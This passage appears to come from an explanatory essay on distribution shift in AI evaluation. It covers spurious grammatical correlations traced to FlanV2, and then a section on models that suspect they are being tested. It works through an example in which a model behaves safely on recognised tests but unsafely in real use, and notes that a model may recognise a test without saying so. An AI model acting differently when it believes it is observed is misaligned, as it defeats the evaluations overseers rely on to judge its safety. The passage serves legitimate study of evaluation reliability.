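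Language models are harder to study in this way, because a researcher needs to know which patterns were in the training data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models rely on links between a sentence's grammatical form and its subject. For example, if most geography questions in the training data share one grammatical form, a model may treat that form as a sign of geography and do worse on questions about other subjects that share it.

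The researchers traced the links to FlanV2, a public collection of instructions for training language models. They call their results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that either model had trained on FlanV2. HELM's designers had the same problem. Not knowing what a model trained on makes the cause of a failure hard to establish, but the failure can still be measured. The researchers also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so the study is weak evidence about newer systems.

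### When a model suspects a test

All these studies assume that a model behaves the same on a test case as on any other case. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in November 2026 that its new Claude Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion of being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this makes real-world behavior harder to predict. The evaluation itself may be what differs between test and use here, whereas a hospital's stain does not depend on whether anyone is evaluating the classifier.

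In the terms of the earlier work, this could be a subpopulation shift with two groups, the cases where the model suspects a test and the cases where it doesn't. Let s be the share of test cases in which it is suspicious, a its rate of unsafe behavior in those cases, and b its rate in the others. The tests then show an overall rate of

s·a + (1 − s)·b

Suppose a model identifies 90% of test cases as likely tests, and behaves unsafely in none of those cases and 5% of the rest. Its rate of unsafe behavior would be 0.5% in testing but 5% in real use, if it never identified real use as a likely test. Reporting the two groups of test cases separately would expose the difference, as worst-group accuracy does for birds and backgrounds. But testers can sort the cases only by whether the model's output mentions being tested, and a model may identify a likely test without mentioning it.
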